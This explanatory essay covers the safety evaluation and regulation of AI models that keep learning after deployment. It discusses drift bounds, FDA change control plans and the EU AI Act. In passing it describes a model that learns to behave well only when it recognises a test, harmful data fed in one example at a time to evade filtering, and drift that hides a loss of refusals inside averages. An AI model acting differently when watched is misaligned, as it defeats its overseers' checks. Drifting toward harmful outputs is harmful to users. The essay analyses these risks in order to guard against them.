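Safety testing of chatbots usually assumes that people will use the version that passed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this assumption fails for a model whose weights change with use. In one example, a coding assistant learns to refuse less often because users object to its refusals. Many of them have legitimate reasons, and nobody is attacking the assistant. In experiments, repeated training has also made models refuse less often, even when the data was harmless.

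Testing the model constantly is not a complete answer. If the model also learns from the tests, it may learn to behave well only when it recognises one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four other responses and says that none is fully developed:

- **Drift bounds** require the model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed its tests, and trigger new tests if it moves too far.
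- **Update logs** record what the model learned during use, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour.
- **Separate components** keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the model and let another part learn.
- **Continuous certification** replaces a single approval with monitoring that regulators can follow in real time.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the LessWrong series, distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can move a model arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that developers tested extensively. It also separates legible updates, such as plain-text notes, from weight changes that people can't easily interpret. The post expresses hope that companies won't release models with unbounded updates to the public, but warns that competition could push them to do so if such models turn out to be much more capable.

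Harmful training data is also harder to filter when a model learns from one interaction at a time. Companies that let customers train a model can check the whole dataset before training, but according to the post, someone who feeds the same examples one by one to a continually learning model would be much harder to catch.

Continuous certification has its own drawbacks. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that each user might end up with a different version, so regulators might want to examine individual copies, which raises privacy concerns. Responsibility also becomes less clear. In his example, a developer prevents a model from discriminating, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate again, though the agent is the least able of the three to detect the change.

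### Why a small change in weights is not enough

The distance the weights have moved is the obvious measure for a drift bound, but it is unreliable. In the two-weight network, weights of (10, 0.1) give an output of 1. Raising the first weight by 0.1 changes the output to 1.01, while raising the second by 0.1 changes it to 2. Moving from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10), a distance of about 14, leaves the output unchanged. A limit on weight changes would have to be very tight to prevent harmful updates, and would then also block harmless ones.

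Freezing part of the model has a similar weakness. If the first weight stays at 10 and only the second can learn, changing the second by 0.1 can still double the output. A separate frozen filter that checks every answer gives better protection, because the learning part can't alter it. But the filter may receive kinds of answers its designers never tested.

Measuring changes in behaviour is more useful, but an average can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose a rule allows 1% of a model's answers to change, and harmful requests make up 0.1% of traffic. The model could stop refusing harmful requests entirely and change only a tenth as many answers as the rule allows. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack on image classifiers changed the answers for marked images while the overall mix of answers stayed close to normal.

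A practical drift bound would therefore consist of separate limits for each important behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, each tested on its own set of cases. It would still cover only the behaviours that someone thought to test.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

Medical regulators already have a procedure for approving updates in advance. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance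 explains when a change still requires a new application.

FDA's earlier guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the plan in three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks, including their cumulative effect. If a change fails the agreed tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must not release the change.

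The 2024 guidance gives a hypothetical example of software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original device. If the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application.

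Comparing each update with the original device prevents small declines from adding up. Suppose the original detects 95% of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of one percentage point. The minimum detection rate stays at 94% however many updates follow. If the plan compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could lower detection to 85%. The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version.

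Testing still limits how fast the system can update. If each version is tested on different patients, showing that detection has fallen by less than one percentage point would take about 5,900 unstable patients per version, assuming it hasn't fallen at all. Testing both versions on the same recordings would require fewer patients.

The FDA's guidance sets no maximum update speed. The agency asks manufacturers to state how often they expect to update, which could range from once a year or less to continuously. It will consider automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers define limits on how far these can go. It also asks how they will prevent malicious changes to training data and whether they have a rollback plan.

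Guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may break the law. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general among the FDA's priorities for 2026. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of regulators has issued its own guidance on such plans for software, intended to help align national rules.

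### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. A provider must assess such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

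Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that the plan covers | No new application if the manufacturer follows the plan | No new assessment |
| Change outside the plan | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it affects compliance |
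| New intended purpose | New application | New assessment |

Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most high-risk uses outside regulated products. AI in medical devices more often needs approval from an independent body.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of a closed loop in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. The Act sets no numerical limit on update speed for either purpose.

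Few of these duties apply yet. Amendments have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Private operators with systems already on the market generally come under the duties only if they later change the design significantly, so some may have a reason to avoid major updates.

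### When slow approval leaves known faults in use

A rule that delays bad updates also delays repairs. Suppose a deployed system succeeds in 89% of cases and a new version would restore the rate to 90%. At 100,000 cases a day, each day of delay causes 1,000 extra failures. Testing the repair on half the traffic takes about six hours, during which the old version causes about 116 extra failures. A 90-day review would cause 90,000, so most of the extra failures in this example come from the review procedure rather than from collecting the evidence.

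Rollback can shorten the delay if an earlier version lacked the fault, but it can't repair a fault that every version shares. The LessWrong post lists faster correction as a possible benefit of continual learning, because developers could retrain a model soon after it mishandled a new situation. It also cautions that methods that teach a model new skills well may not correct its behaviour as well.

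Change plans are meant to reduce such delays, but few manufacturers use them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised in the US from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study describes this as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and says that unidentified barriers remain. The figure doesn't show how many patients a faster update would have helped, since some devices may not have needed one.

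The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, whose outputs vary and are harder to test in advance. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency might also let manufacturers use shadow running, among other methods, to confirm that a device works, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). These ideas come from an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no requirements, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses.

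The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its members include device manufacturers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern about delay doesn't depend on their interests. Accepting more uncertainty before approval makes sense for faults that monitoring can detect quickly. It is much riskier for a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, because detecting that the rate had doubled could take a year for a device that handles 1,000 cases a day.
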